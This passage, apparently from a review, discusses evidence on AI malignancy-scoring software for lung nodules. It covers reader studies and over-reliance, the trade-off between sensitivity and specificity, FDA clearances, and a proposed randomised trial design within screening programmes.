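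After seeing the model's score, the readers in Kim and colleagues' study gave fewer cancers an estimated risk below 5 per cent, so over-reliance on the score did not outweigh its benefit in that study. But those readers expected many cancers. A radiologist who expects about one cancer in 50 nodules may be less likely to question a low score.

The Japanese radiologists apparently noticed when the software was unhelpful. They rated it at least somewhat useful for 97 per cent of the cancers on which it performed well, but for only 38 per cent of those on which it performed poorly. These radiologists had 10 to 40 years' experience and had been warned that the system could be wrong, so less experienced or less cautious users might be easier to mislead.

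Santos, Santos and colleagues, in *Evaluation of the influence of human factors towards a new AI-CADe/x system*, examined the attitudes of 12 radiologists who read 240 cases with and without software. The five who were willing to consider its suggestions even when these contradicted their first impression gained 6.25 per cent on average, while the seven who tended to stick with their own view gained 3.02 per cent. The reported difference is significant (p = 0.028), but the interval for the group of five runs from a loss of 1.95 per cent to a gain of 8.35. The result also concerns reluctance to follow the software rather than over-reliance on it.

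Kiraly and colleagues suggest measuring over-reliance directly through studies with "sham AI", in which investigators deliberately show readers some wrong results. Researchers have already used this method with chest X-rays and mammograms. Deciding what to tell the readers is difficult, because a warning that some scores are false would make them more suspicious than they would be at work.

A model's score may not help readers who are about as good as the model or better. MacMahon's Chicago readers, for example, did not improve after seeing the PanCan result.

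### Software that finds and measures nodules

Specificity fell with software in the review by Geppert and colleagues but rose in the studies of Kim and of Kiraly, most likely because the software had a different purpose. The products in Geppert's review mainly find and measure nodules. A radiologist who sees more nodules, or larger measurements, will put more people under surveillance. A malignancy score can also give a radiologist a reason to leave a nodule alone.

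Ewals and colleagues also found that specificity mostly fell with software for finding nodules but rose with software for predicting malignancy, by 2.6 to 42 percentage points in the three studies that reported it. Sensitivity rose in two of those three studies and fell in the other.

Geppert and colleagues' illustration of how many extra people might end up under surveillance therefore does not predict the effect of a risk model. The two studies behind it also imply very different trade-offs:

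| | Korean screening programme | American reader study |
|---|---|---|
| Change in sensitivity | +3 points | +15 points |
| Change in specificity | −8 points | −6 points |
| Extra cancers found per million screened | 150 | 750 |
| Extra people without cancer under surveillance | 79,600 | 59,700 |
| Extra people under surveillance per extra cancer | about 530 | 80 |

The Korean figures come from actual screening and show a much worse trade-off. But they compare 1,821 people screened before the software was introduced with 4,666 others screened afterwards, so differences between the groups could explain part of the change.

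All eleven studies were at high risk of bias. Many used sets of scans with added nodules and had readers work under laboratory conditions, and in some, different people read the scans with and without the software. In the British study mentioned earlier, the two radiographers with software identified 71 per cent of the people with nodules that needed follow-up, compared with 91 per cent for the radiologists without it. The software did not make up for the radiographers' lack of training in reading chest CT, but this comparison cannot show whether it would have helped the radiologists.

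### From a new estimate to different care

Changing a risk estimate can affect an AUC, but even a more accurate estimate helps a patient only if it changes a decision. Suppose a radiologist puts the risk of a 7 mm solid nodule at 8 per cent and lowers it to 3 per cent after seeing a model's score. Under the published PanCan cut-offs, the next scan would move from three months to one year. Under Lung-RADS, the person would return in six months either way, because the category of a solid nodule on a first scan depends on its size. A change from 40 to 55 per cent would not change the decision under the PanCan cut-offs, since both figures lead to a referral.

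In Kim and colleagues' study, agreement about the next step rose less than agreement about risk. Readers with similar risk estimates may still have disagreed about what to do, which is unsurprising because they knew nothing about the patients. In Kiraly and colleagues' study, the software increased the share of people without cancer for whom radiologists recommended no extra follow-up, from 57 to 63 per cent in the American part and from 61 to 66 per cent in the Japanese part. However, the radiologists made these recommendations for a study, with no patient awaiting the result.

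Doctors also depart from rules. In the British study, experienced radiologists' decisions at work matched national guidance 72 per cent of the time. A programme that added risk scores to its rules could expect doctors to depart from those rules sometimes too.

Ewals and colleagues describe a simulation in which researchers moved nodules up or down a Lung-RADS category according to an algorithm's prediction. The researchers estimated that this would save 72 dollars per person screened. The estimate assumes that doctors would act on the new categories, which the simulation did not test.

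### Approvals and programme rules

The FDA has cleared at least three products that score a nodule's malignancy:

| Product | Cleared | Intended for | Readers and cases | AUC without and with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optellum's Virtual Nodule Clinic | March 2021 | incidental nodules, 5–30 mm | 12 and 300 | 0.82 and 0.89 |
| RevealDx's RevealAI-Lung | January 2026 | incidental nodules, 6–15 mm | 10 and 108 | 0.54 and 0.72 |
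| Median's eyonis LCS | February 2026 | screening | 16 and 480 | 0.83 and 0.84 |

Optellum's product and RevealAI-Lung are explicitly not indicated for lung cancer screening, even though 95 per cent of the nodules used to train Optellum's network came from screening. Eyonis LCS, which the FDA (2026) cleared on 6 February, finds nodules and scores them. According to Innolitics, it is for people eligible for screening, except those with only pure ground-glass cancers or with tumours in the centre of the chest. Radiologists are to use it as a concurrent reader, and it does not replace their judgement.

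The product with the largest gain also had the lowest baseline. In Innolitics' *RevealAI-Lung*, the ten radiologists had an average AUC of 0.538 without the software, barely better than guessing. This is partly because the benign and malignant nodules were similar in size, but radiologists reached 0.70 on LUNA25's nodules, which were also size-matched. Such a low baseline leaves a lot of room for improvement. The summary gives no AUC for the software alone on these cases, so it is unclear whether radiologists using the software did better than the software would have done by itself.

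US rules help explain why manufacturers run studies like these. For software that helps doctors characterise suspicious lesions, the regulation quoted in Innolitics' *Optellum Virtual Nodule Clinic, Optellum software, Optellum platform* requires tests showing that the product improves readers' performance, judged by measures such as sensitivity, specificity or an ROC curve. Manufacturers must also test the software alone. The regulation does not require evidence that patients have fewer biopsies, earlier diagnoses or longer lives. To be cleared, a product must also be "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. RevealDx compared its product with Optellum's, and Optellum had compared its own with software for breast MRI.

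AuntMinnie's *Median gets CE marking for lung cancer screening software* reports that Eyonis LCS has also received European certification. The evidence for products certified in Europe is often limited. In ESR's survey of 16 nodule products, six had no peer-reviewed publications. The other ten had 60 studies between them, of which 7 per cent were prospective and 45 per cent were independent of the vendor. Seventy per cent of the studies measured the software's accuracy alone, 25 per cent examined its effect on diagnostic decisions, and none reported outcomes for patients or society.

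Some screening programmes already use software or risk formulas. Australia's national programme uses the PanCan model for first scans, and software supports the lung health checks in England, according to Geppert and colleagues. Germany launched a national screening programme in April 2026, according to HLTH (2026), a health-industry news site. Programmes like these could test whether a deep network's score improves care, because they already follow many people for years.

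### A trial within a screening programme

A useful trial would enrol people whose screening scan shows a nodule in the size range where doctors are unsure what to do. In every group, a radiologist with access to prior scans and medical records would first record a risk estimate and a recommendation. The organisers would then assign people at random to one of three groups:

- The first recommendation stands.
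- The radiologist looks again without a score and may revise it.
- The radiologist looks again with the model's score and may revise it.

The group that gets a second look without the model's score would provide the control that Kim and colleagues' study lacked. The organisers would have to choose the thresholds beforehand, using other patients' data, and specify the follow-up for each estimate. Otherwise, a better estimate might not change care.

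With the first estimates locked, investigators could also study over-reliance without showing anyone a false score. Once the outcomes were known, they could count how often radiologists had moved towards a correct score and how often towards a wrong one. They could also calculate how accurate the model was on its own for the same nodules, by running it in the background in the two groups without scores.

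If a trial randomises individual patients, radiologists may learn from the scores they see for some patients and read other patients' scans differently. Randomising whole hospitals could avoid this, but the trial would need more patients because people at the same hospital tend to receive similar care.

The main outcomes should be things that happen to patients: early repeat scans and biopsies for benign nodules, delays in diagnosing cancer, and the stage of cancers at diagnosis. Showing that a score reduces unnecessary scans would be fairly easy. Suppose the score lowers the share of people with benign nodules who have an early repeat scan from 30 to 25 per cent. Each group would need about 1,700 people with benign nodules for a 90 per cent chance of detecting the difference.

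Showing that the score is safe would take far more people. Suppose radiologists now send 10 per cent of people with cancer back to routine yearly screening, and the organisers want to rule out a rise to 15 per cent. For the same 90 per cent chance of success, each group would need about 750 people with cancer, which means about 15,000 people per group if 5 per cent of the nodules are malignant. A trial of 1,700 people per group could show a clear reduction in unnecessary scans but would have only about 85 cancers in each group, too few to tell whether using the score led to more late diagnoses.
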